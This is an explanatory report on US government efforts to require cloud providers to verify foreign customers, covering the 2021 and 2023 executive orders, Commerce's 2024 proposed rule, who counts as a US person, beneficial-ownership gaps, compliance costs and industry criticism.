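# Foreign-customer checks in US cloud rules for AI computing power

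## How US cloud rules came to ask who foreign customers are

Since 2021 the US government has tried to make American cloud companies find out who their foreign customers are. A cloud company rents out computers in its data centers, and many of its customers sign up online without meeting anyone who works there. President Donald Trump ordered the first rules in January 2021 to help investigators trace foreign hackers. In October 2023 President Joe Biden added a requirement that cloud companies tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large artificial intelligence (AI) model on their machines. The Commerce Department proposed a rule covering both duties in January 2024. Under the proposal, cloud companies would not verify or report on "US persons", a legal category that includes citizens, permanent residents, entities organised under US law and anyone located in the country.

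An American company can train a dangerous AI model as easily as a foreign one can, so the exemption for American customers leaves the government's aim unclear. It may have wanted mainly to catch hackers, or to keep computing power from rival states. Or it may have been tentatively moving towards oversight of AI development in general, starting with the customers it had the clearest legal power to ask about.

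### Renting computers

The rules apply to "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), in which a customer rents processing power, storage or network capacity and runs software it chooses on it. The provider maintains the physical machines, while the customer controls the operating system, stored data and applications. Web email is not IaaS, because the customer can use only the program the provider supplies.

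The legal definition comes from the White House's *Executive Order 13984* (2021), hereafter the 2021 order. It is broad, covering free trials as well as paid accounts. It includes "virtual private servers", which are slices of one physical machine that several customers share, and "bare-metal" servers, which are whole machines used by one customer. The law firm Steptoe noted that it could also cover information technology companies not usually considered cloud providers.

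AI developers are among the heaviest users of rented machines. To train a large model, a developer runs a vast number of calculations over a huge body of text, images or other data, adjusting billions of numerical settings inside the model until its outputs improve. This can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. People in the field call this computing power "compute". Many developers rent it because buying the chips and building a data center with enough electricity and cooling to run them costs more than they can raise, and because they may need all the chips for only one training run.

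Cloud companies have information that governments mostly lack. A provider knows which accounts are using thousands of chips at once, and may know or be able to find out who is behind them. This report uses "compute visibility" to mean a government's knowledge of who is using large amounts of compute and for what.

### Know-your-customer rules

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule legally requires a business to establish who its customers are. The best-known KYC rules apply to banks. Before a US bank opens an account, it collects the customer's name, address, date of birth and an identification number, such as a taxpayer or passport number. This step is called identification. The bank then has to check these details, for instance against a passport or a credit bureau's records, which is called verification. The bank sets out its methods for both steps in a written Customer Identification Program.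 It keeps the records for years after the account closes, so that investigators who trace a suspicious payment to the account can learn whose it was. Banks also monitor accounts and report suspicious transactions to the Treasury Department. These checks apply to both American and foreign customers.

Commerce borrowed both the method and the name "Customer Identification Program" for the cloud. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce best known for running export controls, issued a press release with the proposal, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024). It described KYC duties in other industries as a way for businesses to spot customers who might commit fraud or theft or help terrorists. Steptoe also compared the 2021 order to Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which lets the Treasury restrict American banks' dealings with foreign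 countries and institutions that it considers a serious money-laundering risk. The order would give Commerce a roughly equivalent power to make cloud companies refuse or limit certain foreign accounts.

The comparison with banking is limited because banks had long kept records of who owned each account, and the law built on that practice. Cloud companies had no such common practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), reports that when Commerce asked in 2021 what providers collected before opening an account, the answers showed no uniform set of data. Providers normally asked for an email address and a means of payment, which prove little about a person who is trying to hide.

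### Hackers on American servers

Trump's 2021 order responded to a problem in investigating foreign hackers who rent servers from American companies. When a hacker launches an attack from a rented server, investigators trace the attack to the server, identify the company that owns it and demand its records through a subpoena, warrant or other legal process. By the time they finish, according to the White House, the hacker has often moved to replacement servers and destroyed the evidence on the old ones. The provider's account records may be the only evidence left, and they won't identify the hacker if the account was opened with a false name and a throwaway email address.

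Resellers make hackers harder to trace. A foreign reseller is a foreign business or individual that buys server capacity from an American provider and resells it. When a hacker rents from a reseller, the provider's records list the reseller as the customer, and the reseller may never have asked who the hacker was. Bureau of Industry and Security officials later added that short rentals also make it harder to identify a hacker's victims and help them repair the damage.

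American surveillance law contributed to the difficulty. The National Security Agency, which collects intelligence on foreign targets, has much narrower powers to watch activity on servers inside the United States than abroad. General Paul Nakasone, who then led both the agency and the military's Cyber Command, told a Senate committee in March 2021 that foreign hackers understood this and were using American infrastructure, where his organisations had a blind spot. If customer records were kept, investigators could request them after finding a suspicious server, though the agency's surveillance powers would stay the same.

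Trump therefore told Commerce to require a fairly detailed file on each foreign account holder. Under the White House order it would contain at least:

- the person's name, address and national identification number;
- the means and source of payment, down to card numbers or cryptocurrency wallet addresses;
- an email address and telephone contact details;
- the internet addresses from which the person used or administered the account, with the date and time of each access.

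The last item would be especially useful for reconstructing an attack, because it links an account to particular connections at particular times. A regulator interested in AI would find little in the file, since it does not record how much compute the customer used or what the customer ran. The words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in the order.

In a White House statement on the day of the order, the national security adviser Robert O'Brien said that abuse of American IaaS was behind "every cyber incident during the last four years". His two examples were the intrusions at the cybersecurity company FireEye and at SolarWinds, whose network software thousands of organisations used. Taken literally, the claim is hard to believe, and O'Brien offered no figures for it. Three years later the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, complained in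 its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the government had still published little about the exact nature of the threat or how identity checks would reduce it.

The complaint is fair as far as the public record goes. The mechanism that Trump and later Commerce described is plausible, since rented servers give hackers a cheap and disposable way to hide. But neither the order nor the opening statement of the 2024 proposal counts the cases in which a verified name would have led investigators to anyone. Some respondents to Commerce's 2021 questions doubted that verification would help, because capable hackers know how to get past an identity check.

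### From hackers to AI training

The legal basis for the rules dates to April 1, 2015, when President Barack Obama declared a national emergency over "malicious cyber-enabled activities" by people wholly or largely outside the United States. He acted under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president regulate many kinds of foreign transaction after declaring an emergency about a foreign threat. Obama used it to block hackers' property. Trump relied on the same emergency when he signed the 2021 order on January 19, his last full day in office.

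The order gave Commerce 180 days, until mid-July 2021, to propose regulations. The new administration missed that date. On September 24, 2021, it published a preliminary request for comments instead. It received 21 comments, which the Bureau of Industry and Security later summarised in its proposal. Commenters generally supported requiring providers to verify all prospective customers. Most also warned of substantial costs, and many asked for flexibility to match the checks to each customer's risk. Some feared that foreign customers would move to foreign cloud companies if the United States threatened to cut off accounts. More than two years then passed without a proposal.

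Biden brought AI into the cloud rules with Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023 and called the 2023 order in this report. Only a small part of this long order on AI policy dealt with the cloud. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Biden told Commerce to require American providers to report whenever a foreign person did business with them to train a large AI model that might be useful for hacking. He also dealt with the reseller problem more directly than Trump had. American providers would have to ensure that their foreign resellers verified foreign customers, and stop supplying any reseller that failed to pass on reports of large training runs.

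Three months later, on January 29, 2024, Commerce published a proposal to carry out both orders (the 2024 proposed rule). Commerce presented AI as an addition to the hacking problem. Its Bureau of Industry and Security first described stolen data, espionage and disposable servers, then turned to large-scale computing infrastructure that foreigners can rent. The bureau's stated worry was that a hostile customer could use this infrastructure to train a model that would assist or automate hacking. In the draft regulation's statement of purpose, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, Commerce explained that providers are to keep records and verify foreign customers "in order to facilitate law enforcement requests for such records".

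The press release of the same day was broader in tone, with the Bureau of Industry and Security citing national security risks from "frontier" AI models, meaning the most capable ones, alongside the abuse of cloud services. Alan Estevez, the Commerce under secretary in charge of the bureau, returned to the narrower theme, saying the proposal put "foreign malicious cyber actors on notice". The legal text deserves more weight than the publicity because Commerce could use emergency powers only for the emergency a president had declared, which concerned cyber attacks from abroad. A report on AI training could fit under that emergency if the model might become a hacking tool, but would have been much harder to justify if the model worried officials for some other reason, such as help with making a biological weapon.

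A program within the Bureau of Industry and Security drafted the cloud proposal. The program, housed there since 2022, protects American information and communications systems from foreign adversaries, usually by deciding whether foreign technology is safe to let into the country. The cloud proposal instead concerned who abroad was using American technology, which is closer to the traditional work of the bureau's export-control staff.

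### What is in force now

The 2024 proposed rule is still a proposal. The comment period closed on April 29, 2024. Commerce had not issued a final rule when Biden left office in January 2025, and there is no sign that it has since finished the rule or formally withdrawn it. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University research project that tracks AI laws, still listed the rule as not enacted in March 2025.

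Later evidence comes mainly from the Unified Agenda, the published list of regulations that federal agencies are working on. Two trade publications reviewed Commerce's entries for spring 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) lists many of the bureau's planned rules, but not the foreign-customer rule. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg also omits it, both from the trade rules that Commerce expected to issue within a year and from those it had withdrawn. Both publications list a different cloud rule that is easily confused with this one. That rule would regulate cloud services sold by companies under a foreign adversary's control, whereas the 2024 proposal concerns the buyers of cloud services.

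The omission suggests that the rule was not close to completion, but it does not prove that Commerce had dropped it, because neither publication printed the whole agenda. Being listed also matters more than it used to, because Trump has barred agencies from issuing most rules that are missing from the latest agenda unless the director of the White House budget office approves in writing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations*. Since the bar depends on the newest edition, the 2025 agenda shows where the rule stood that year, but not whether Commerce may issue it now.

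Trump revoked one of the two orders behind the proposal, the 2023 order, on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. He left the other, his own 2021 order, in place. The national emergency behind the 2021 order lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Trump extended it for a year beyond April 1, 2026, in the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), dated March 24, 2026. He named the 2021 order among the measures taken under the emergency and noted that the 2023 order had been revoked.

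The 2021 order is in force, but it imposes nothing on cloud companies by itself. It requires Commerce to propose regulations, which Commerce has done, but sets no deadline for finishing them. Until a final rule exists, neither order requires American providers to verify foreign customers. Commerce also cannot yet use the 2021 order's power to make providers block or restrict foreign accounts, because the White House postponed that power until at least 180 days after the final identity rules.

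If Commerce wanted to finish the rule, the identity checks would be easier than the AI training reports, because the 2021 order that calls for the checks is still in force and the order that called for the reports is not. Commerce might argue that the general powers in the 2021 order cover the reports too, since they concern models that could be used in hacking, but that order calls for records of who customers are and contains no instruction to report what they train. The department relied on export-control rules instead for its latest restrictions on foreign use of American compute, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

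## Who counts as a foreign customer

The checks in the 2024 proposed rule depend on one legal category, the US person. Commerce took the definition almost word for word from Trump's 2021 order.

### The definitions

In the proposal, a "person" is an individual or an entity, such as a corporation, partnership or trust. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined US persons as US citizens, lawful permanent residents (green card holders), anyone located in the United States, and entities organised under the laws of the United States or any jurisdiction within it, including their foreign branches.

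Meeting one of these conditions is enough. Citizens and permanent residents remain US persons when they live abroad, and a tourist or a student on a visa is a US person for as long as the visit lasts. The bureau set no minimum stay. A company's status depends on the law under which it was set up, regardless of its managers' nationality. A US company's foreign branch is a US person because it belongs to the same legal entity as the head office, but a foreign subsidiary is a foreign person because it is a separate company under foreign law.

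A foreign person is any person who is not a US person, and a foreign customer is any customer who is a foreign person. The customer is whoever contracts with the provider for an account. If an engineer in Mumbai logs in to an Ohio manufacturer's account, the manufacturer is still the customer, even though the engineer is using the rented servers from abroad.

The bureau told providers to look at beneficial owners as well, because otherwise anyone abroad could avoid the checks by registering a company in Delaware. A beneficial owner is an individual who either exercises "substantial control" over the customer or owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. A company is a domestic customer, exempt from the checks, only if the provider determines that the company and all its beneficial owners are US persons. *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, by lawyers at Crowell & Moring, also reads the proposal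 as requiring verification when a customer has a foreign beneficial owner.

The 25 percent threshold can miss foreign ownership that is split among several people. If five people in Shanghai each own a fifth of a Delaware company, none of them reaches the threshold. The company then has a foreign beneficial owner only if one of the five, or someone else abroad, has substantial control. The bureau did not define "substantial control" and asked the public what the term should mean.

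The proposal would impose duties only on a "US provider", meaning any US person that offers IaaS, including an American reseller that buys capacity from a larger cloud company. A company formed in the United States is a US person whoever owns it, so a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary formed in California would also have to check its foreign customers.

The bureau did not extend the term to the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies. Several companies and groups that answered its 2021 questions had argued that Trump's order concerned threats from American cloud services, not from those of foreign subsidiaries. A foreign subsidiary could still come under the rule indirectly, as a foreign reseller, if it opened an account with an American provider to supply IaaS to others.

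### Seven customers

The table applies these definitions to seven customers.

| Customer | US person? | Would the provider have to verify identity? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese student in Boston | Yes, by location | No |
| A US citizen in Berlin | Yes, by citizenship | No |
| A British AI lab renting servers in Virginia | No | Yes |
| A Delaware company owned by one Chinese citizen in Shanghai | Yes, by incorporation | Yes, because of the owner |
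| A Delaware subsidiary of a widely held Chinese company | Yes, by incorporation | Only if a foreign individual has substantial control |
| A Californian AI lab | Yes, by incorporation | Only if it has a foreign beneficial owner |
| A customer of a US provider's Irish subsidiary | Could be either | No, unless the subsidiary is a foreign reseller and the customer is foreign |

A student from Shanghai who is studying in Boston is a US person only while in the country. On a summer visit home, the student becomes a foreign person, even though the account is the same. Providers would have to recheck customers' information periodically, but the bureau gave no instructions for customers whose status changes. An American working in Berlin remains a US person because citizenship does not depend on location, while a German colleague there would be a foreign customer.

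A British lab that uses servers in Virginia is a foreign customer, because the test depends on where the customer is located, not where the servers are. The answer would be less clear if the lab also had an office in San Francisco. "Any person located in the United States" can include a company, and the bureau did not explain when a company with offices in several countries counts as located in one of them.

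A Delaware company with a single owner in Shanghai is a US person. The provider would still have to verify the owner, because he owns far more than 25 percent of the company and, assuming he holds no green card, is not a US person. The bureau evidently expected providers to report AI training by such companies too, since its list of required details begins with the name of the "foreign customer or foreign beneficial owner of the customer".

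A large Chinese corporation could be harder to catch than this one man. Suppose a corporation listed in Hong Kong owns all of a Delaware subsidiary, and the corporation's largest individual shareholder has 8 percent. The parent cannot be a beneficial owner because it is not an individual, and the shareholder's stake is too small. The outcome then depends on whom the undefined phrase "substantial control" covers. If it covers the parent's chief executive in China, the subsidiary has a foreign beneficial owner and the provider must verify that person. If it covers only the manager who runs the subsidiary from an office in California, every beneficial owner is a US person and the subsidiary is exempt. Commerce avoided this problem in its 2026 remote access rule, which depends on where a company has its headquarters.

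The duty to report AI training would still seem to apply if the subsidiary trained a model for its Chinese parent. The duty covers deals "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person", and the parent is a foreign person even though it cannot be a beneficial owner. But the bureau also wrote that none of the new regulations would apply to an account opened for use by a US person whose beneficial owners were all US persons. It did not explain which provision would prevail if the subsidiary rented the servers in its own name and then gave the finished model to its parent.

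The Californian lab would usually be exempt. A French founder who lives in San Francisco is a US person by location, so even a majority stake would not affect the exemption. If she moved back to Paris and kept a 30 percent stake, the provider would have to verify her. A foreign government's investment fund with the same stake would not be a beneficial owner, because a fund is not an individual. However, someone who personally controlled the fund's stake might be one.

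Whether the customer in Ireland must be verified depends on how the cloud company has arranged its business. If the Irish subsidiary runs its own data center, it is neither a US provider nor a reseller, and it has no duty to verify anyone. If it resells capacity from an account with its American parent, it is a foreign reseller and must verify its foreign customers. An American cloud company could therefore avoid the checks for some customers by having a foreign subsidiary own the machines and sign the contracts.

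### Allies and adversaries

The definition of a foreign person does not list countries. A British lab, a Japanese university and a Chinese weapons manufacturer are all foreign persons, and a provider would have to collect the same minimum information about each. Commerce could single out a country only later, through its power to block or restrict accounts.

Allied governments would be foreign customers as well. BSA (2024), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, noted that the proposal covered government customers and suggested exempting governments that pose little risk. Before Commerce published its proposal, the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a group of industry executives who advise the White House, studied foreign hackers' use of American servers. Its working draft, *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure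 by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), reported concerns from people who had briefed the committee that Europeans might see the checks as a new surveillance program that discriminated against them.

Treating all foreign customers alike makes some sense if the purpose is to trace hackers, who can open accounts from any country. It is much less suited to denying China computing power, because providers would build files on thousands of British and Japanese customers while the Delaware subsidiary of a large Chinese corporation might be exempt.

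### Passing as American

A foreign actor might try to avoid verification by posing as a US person. For example, it could form a US company and conceal who owns it, perhaps by naming an American as the owner, or it could sign up under a real American's name.

The best-documented case involves a Singaporean, Ho Jun Jia, who used stolen identities to obtain a very large amount of computing power. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Washington (*Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power*), Ho opened accounts in late 2017 with the name and credit card details of a well-known California video game developer. He also used the identities of a Texas resident and the founder of an Indian technology company. He set up many false email accounts and persuaded the cloud companies to give him more processing power, greater account privileges and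 more time to pay. For a short time he was among the largest users of Amazon's cloud service by volume of data. The game developer's financial staff paid some of the bills before anyone noticed the fraud.

The Californian whose identity Ho used was Marc Merrill, a co-founder of Riot Games. Ho had acquired the personal data of 70 people on the dark web, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mined Over Matter* (2024). He obtained about $5.4 million worth of services from Amazon and Google. Police in Singapore arrested him in September 2019. A Singapore court sentenced him to 10 years in prison in June 2022, according to The Star's *S'porean jailed for using identities of two including Riot Games co-founder* (2022).

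Ho wanted the servers to mine cryptocurrency, not to attack anyone or train an AI model. His case is relevant because mining also takes a lot of computing power, and he obtained it with a name, an email address and a payment card that all appeared to belong to an American. Under the 2024 proposal, the providers would have had to use "reasonable due diligence" before accepting that he was a US person. A phone call to Merrill's office might have exposed him, but Ho was good at persuading the companies' staff. If he had still passed as Merrill, he would have been exempt from every further check.

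A hacker can also take over an American's existing account. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a robust criminal market in stolen login details for cloud accounts, many of them dormant. A hacker who buys these details does not have to sign up, so no one asks his nationality, and the provider's records lead investigators to the American owner.

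There is much less evidence that foreign customers use US shell companies, which do little or no business. NSTAC's draft lists several ways to pass as a US person, including using American internet addresses, telephone numbers and street addresses, but not forming a company. A shell company would be a plausible disguise for a large AI developer, since an individual who suddenly rented thousands of chips would attract attention. But it is unclear how often foreign actors have rented servers this way, or whether they have needed to, since an email address and a means of payment were normally enough to open an account.

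Trump seems to have foreseen that Americans could become involved in foreign hacking. In his 2021 executive order, he asked the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security to report on foreign hackers' methods, including how far people in the United States were "compromised or unwittingly involved".

NSTAC went further and concluded that extra requirements for foreigners alone would give hackers a stronger reason to pose as Americans. The committee had asked government agencies, companies and other groups whether they could tell foreign users from domestic ones, and none had an easy or consistent answer. Some of the people who briefed it also expected the market in stolen identities to grow. The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comment on Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) argues that state-backed hackers are the most likely to succeed in posing as US persons. The council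 represents more than 270 American companies that do business in China, including cloud providers.

Both groups speak for companies that would have to pay for the checks, and neither offers figures. NSTAC admitted that it had seen no rigorous study of attempts to separate foreign abusers from domestic ones. Checks could still deter some less capable hackers, since stealing an identity or recruiting an American front takes more effort than inventing an email address, and each can leave evidence. But the exemption does create the incentive that NSTAC describes, because customers can skip verification by falsely claiming to be American, which they could not do if providers verified everyone.

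### Finding the owners of a US company

A provider that doubts a Delaware company's account of its owners has few other sources to check, because most US states do not record beneficial owners when a company forms. BSA complained that providers would have to search for ownership information on every customer, regardless of its size or whether it was a public company, and that staff would have to evaluate documents in many languages by hand.

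Congress tried to create a national record of company owners through the Corporate Transparency Act, enacted on January 1, 2021. The act required companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the Treasury that deals with money laundering. FinCEN's reporting rule would have covered about 32.6 million entities, according to the law firm Sidley's *U.S. FinCEN Issues Final Rule Ending Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirement*. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. In August 2026 it made the exemption permanent and said it would delete the information it held on US persons, according to its *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026).

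The exemption removed a source of information for government investigators, but not for cloud companies. Investigators could have compared what a company told its cloud provider with what it told the Treasury. Now a company that hides a foreign owner has to deceive only the provider. Sidley describes the register as a secure, nonpublic database, so a provider could not simply have looked up a customer in it.

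The exemption also benefits the owner in Shanghai. Under the 2024 proposal, a cloud provider would have to verify him, but his Delaware company no longer has to report him to the Treasury. If he registered a Chinese company to do business in the United States, that company would generally have to report him, because foreign companies must still report their foreign owners. The Treasury might keep an earlier filing that named him, since it plans to delete only the records of people it reasonably believes to be US persons. If he had hidden behind an American front, it would delete the front's record.

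A group of state attorneys general has sued to overturn the exemption and asked the court to stop FinCEN from deleting records in the meantime. It is unclear whether the deletion has begun, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. If the states win, American companies may have to report their owners again, but cloud providers would still need separate permission to see the reports.

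## Identifying every customer but verifying only foreign ones

Under the 2024 proposed rule, each American provider would write a Customer Identification Program describing how it identifies its customers and verifies the foreign ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security would let companies design their own programs, since a company that leases thousands of chips to corporations faces different risks from one that rents cheap virtual servers to anyone with a payment card. Every program would still have to meet minimum requirements. The Bureau expected companies to comply within a year of a final rule.

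### Opening an account

A provider would first determine whether a new customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, and could decide for itself what to ask. If the customer or any owner was foreign, the provider would have to compile a file much like the one in the 2021 order, with contact and payment details and a log of the internet addresses from which the customer used the account. The bureau left out the national identification number that Trump had wanted, because public comments had convinced it that checking these numbers would be unnecessary and too burdensome. It added the places from which the customer would use the service and, for an organisation, the names of the beneficial owners and the jurisdiction under whose laws the organisation exists.

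Next, the provider would verify the customer's identity until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. It could rely on documents such as passports, as long as its program listed the documents it accepted and explained how it would check that they were valid. It could also use other methods, such as checking the customer's details against a commercial database. If the provider could not verify a company's identity either way, it would look into the people responsible for the account, including those who signed for it.

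The provider would have to decide in advance when to refuse or close the account of a customer who failed these checks, and how to help a genuine customer it had wrongly rejected. The bureau was less clear about what should happen during a check. It told providers to verify customers before opening an account, but also to set terms for using an account during verification, such as restricted permissions or closer monitoring. It then asked the public whether to allow early access at all. This matters for tracing hackers, who may need a server only briefly.

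The provider would keep its records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. The records would include a copy or description of each document the provider relied on, the results of any other checks, and an explanation of how the provider resolved any discrepancy. The bureau chose two years to give investigators time to request the records once they became suspicious of an account. Customers would have to tell the provider about new beneficial owners, and the provider would recheck its information periodically.

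### Resellers, certificates and penalties

An American provider could sell to a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran an identification program that met the same requirements. If Commerce asked for the reseller's written program, the provider would have to hand it over within ten days. If the provider received evidence that the reseller was neglecting the checks, or making no good-faith effort to keep hackers out, it would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. It would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem. The bureau could not estimate how many foreign resellers there were, because only the providers had that information.

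Every year the provider would certify to Commerce that it had reviewed and updated its program. It would also report:

- how it verified customers;
- how it detected hacking and large AI training runs;
- how many customers it had;
- which foreign resellers it supplied;
- how many foreign accounts it had failed to verify, with details of each.

A provider would not have to name its verified customers to Commerce. It would keep their files until investigators asked for them, so the identity checks alone would not give Commerce a list of who was renting American servers. Commerce could inspect any provider's program, request an audit and recommend changes.

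The bureau proposed a maximum civil penalty of $250,000 per violation, rising with inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that was more. Anyone who wilfully broke the rules could face a criminal fine of up to $1 million, and an individual could also go to prison for up to 20 years.

### The exemption for deterring abuse

A provider could avoid the identification program by persuading Commerce that it had another good way to keep hackers off its servers. It would need an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program" that looked for "red flags", the bureau's term for signs of possible hacking. These might include unusual account activity or suspicious identity documents. When the provider found a red flag, it might contact the customer, monitor or close the account, or notify the police.

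The secretary of commerce would decide on each exemption after consulting defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence officials. Cooperating voluntarily with investigators would count in a provider's favour, as would joining an industry consortium that shared information about threats while protecting customers' privacy. The exemption would not cover the AI training reports, so an exempt provider would still need to know which of its largest customers were foreign.

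Several groups preferred this route because it concentrates on what customers do with their servers, which a provider can monitor whatever their nationality. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, described a joint letter in which it and other associations urged Commerce to focus on deterrence programs and shared security practices instead of identity checks. In *IST submits comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed regulation* (2024), the Institute for Security and Technology also saw promise in the exemption, but wanted Commerce to give companies time to build a program, specify what it must contain and follow a fair procedure before revoking an exemption.

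The draft exemption offered companies little certainty because Commerce could revoke it at any time and had no deadline for deciding on applications. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members include cloud providers, web hosts and domain-name companies, thought few companies would invest in a program on those terms. It also pointed out that providers would have to collect identity documents to watch for suspicious ones, although the exemption was supposed to spare them that task.

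### Telling Americans from foreigners

A provider cannot verify only its foreign customers unless it already knows which customers are foreign. NSTAC had found that companies have no easy way to tell during routine, automated sign-ups. After an attack, investigators have a better chance of working out who was behind an account, but the work is slow and costly.

The bureau gave two different accounts of what providers would have to do about American customers. In the preamble, which explains the draft regulation, it wrote that providers' identification programs would collect the minimum required data from all prospective customers. But providers "would not be required to verify the identity" of US persons unless a foreign beneficial owner joined the account or someone resold the service to a foreign person.

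Section 7.302(d) of the draft regulation itself requires the minimum file only for foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, but a provider would also have to use "reasonable due diligence to ascertain the true identity" of anyone who claimed to be a US person. One paragraph exempts an account once the provider "determines" that the customer and all the beneficial owners are US persons. Another exempts it once the provider "verifies" this by the same methods used for foreign customers. Taken literally, the second version means that US customers might have to prove their identity, for example with a passport, to be exempt from an identity check.

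Under a more lenient reading, a provider might ask customers whether they were US persons and investigate only when an answer looked wrong, such as when a customer gave an Ohio address but paid with a card from a Vietnamese bank. A company could defend this approach, since the bureau wanted checks to be "reasonable" and to reflect risk. But the bureau never said whether a provider could rely on a customer's own declaration. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition predicted that companies facing large fines would check everyone to be safe. The coalition had an interest in making the burden look large, but the text supports its concern, because a provider would learn whether its checks had been reasonable only after Commerce reviewed them.

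On either reading, domestic customers would give the provider some identifying details when they opened an account, and the provider would test their claim to be American. After that, the provider would have no duty to keep the minimum file on them, log their internet addresses, recheck their details or report their AI training. An American AI lab would therefore answer questions about its identity and owners once. The rules would then no longer cover it, however much compute it rented, unless it later gained a foreign beneficial owner or resold the service abroad. The bureau also asked whether it should require providers to securely delete data for accounts that belonged entirely to US persons.

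Verifying everyone would have avoided the sorting problem, and commenters in 2021 had generally supported it. But the bureau limited verification to foreign customers, explaining that Trump's order concerned foreign hackers and directed it to verify foreign persons.

Some supporters of broad checks may have had aims other than catching hackers. Many commenters asked Commerce to help police obtain data from domain-name companies that European privacy law had made harder to get. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cites a February 2022 comment in which the Motion Picture Association argued that IaaS included web hosting and domain registration. Identity checks on the people who run websites would presumably help film studios fight piracy. In October 2021, Microsoft and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, instead described how providers already watched accounts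 for signs of abuse.

### What the checks would cost

The bureau estimated that the rule would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the bureau did not know how many companies the rule would cover. Its low estimate, 25, includes only a core group of providers operating in the United States. For the high estimate, 1,837, the bureau added all 1,812 firms that the Census Bureau classed as telecommunications resellers in 2020, although it thought most of them did not resell IaaS.

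The table breaks the two estimates down by task. It spreads one-off costs over ten years at a 7 percent discount rate. At 3 percent, the low total falls to $270,672, the figure used in the headline range.

| Task | Low estimate per year | High estimate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | $3,004 | $397,308 |
| Writing an identification program | $25,122 | $2,307,484 |
| Running the checks | $77,880 | $71,532,780 |
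| Updating the program | $97,440 | $72,789,288 |
| Certifying it to Commerce | $34,580 | $6,644,429 |
| Educating foreign resellers | $13,082 | $2,883,744 |
| Processing reports on foreign resellers and AI training | $25,525 | $15,155,250 |
| Total | $276,633 | $171,710,283 |

In its high estimate of the cost of running the checks, the bureau assumed that each firm opens 1,000 new accounts a year that are subject to the rule, and that a manager spends about 20 minutes (0.33 hours) on each. This comes to 330 hours per firm. The bureau valued an hour at $118, twice the average wage of an operations manager, to cover benefits and overheads. Each firm would spend $38,940 a year, and 1,837 firms would spend $71,532,780 in total.

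For the low estimate, the bureau assumed that 20 firms would each open 100 such accounts a year. That makes 2,000 new accounts a year for the whole American industry, which is hard to believe when people all over the world can sign up online. The high estimate probably includes too many firms, but it also assumes 1,000 accounts for each, whether the firm is a small reseller or one of the four large providers that dominate the market.

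The need to separate Americans from foreign customers adds to the uncertainty, because the bureau did not explain whether its account numbers include Americans whom providers check only to confirm that they are American. If providers had to check everyone, each additional million accounts would cost about $39 million, based on the bureau's estimate of 20 minutes per account.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition considered the whole estimate far too low. The bureau had allowed 80 hours of a manager's time, worth $9,440, for writing a program. One coalition member calculated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set one up, because existing sign-up systems were not designed to collect identity documents. The coalition also cited a 2022 survey in which global banks put the cost of one customer review at $500 to $4,500, compared with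 the bureau's $39. The bank figures are probably a poor guide to an ordinary cloud account, because a global bank's review can involve far more than checking a name and address. The engineering costs are a stronger objection, because the bureau's calculation covers managers' and lawyers' time but not new software or outside verification services.

To limit the burden on small companies, the bureau would let an American reseller adopt its supplier's identification program if the supplier agreed. It refused to exempt small companies altogether because, it said, hackers could use any unregulated provider to attack others. The bureau could not put a dollar value on the attacks the checks would prevent, so its analysis does not show whether the benefits would exceed even the low estimate of the costs.

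### False identities

Business groups generally accepted the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American servers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), for instance, called the government's objectives important but raised concerns about how the rule would work. Many critics doubted that identity checks would achieve those objectives. Microsoft asked Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements", according to Friedman's *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (2024).

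Critics often relied on NSTAC, which had concluded that verifying foreign customers under the 2021 order "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign hackers. A capable hacker can pose as an American, break into a server that a legitimate customer already rents, or rent from a foreign company that does not cooperate with American investigators.

NSTAC's conclusion carries some weight because the White House requested the study and the committee approved the report unanimously. But its leaders came from the industry. Scott Charney of Microsoft chaired the committee, and Stephen Schmidt of Amazon and Hock Tan of Broadcom led the study, according to NSTAC's *Member Conference Call* (2023). When Tan presented the findings, he stated the conclusion more cautiously, saying that identity checks alone were unlikely to reduce abuse.

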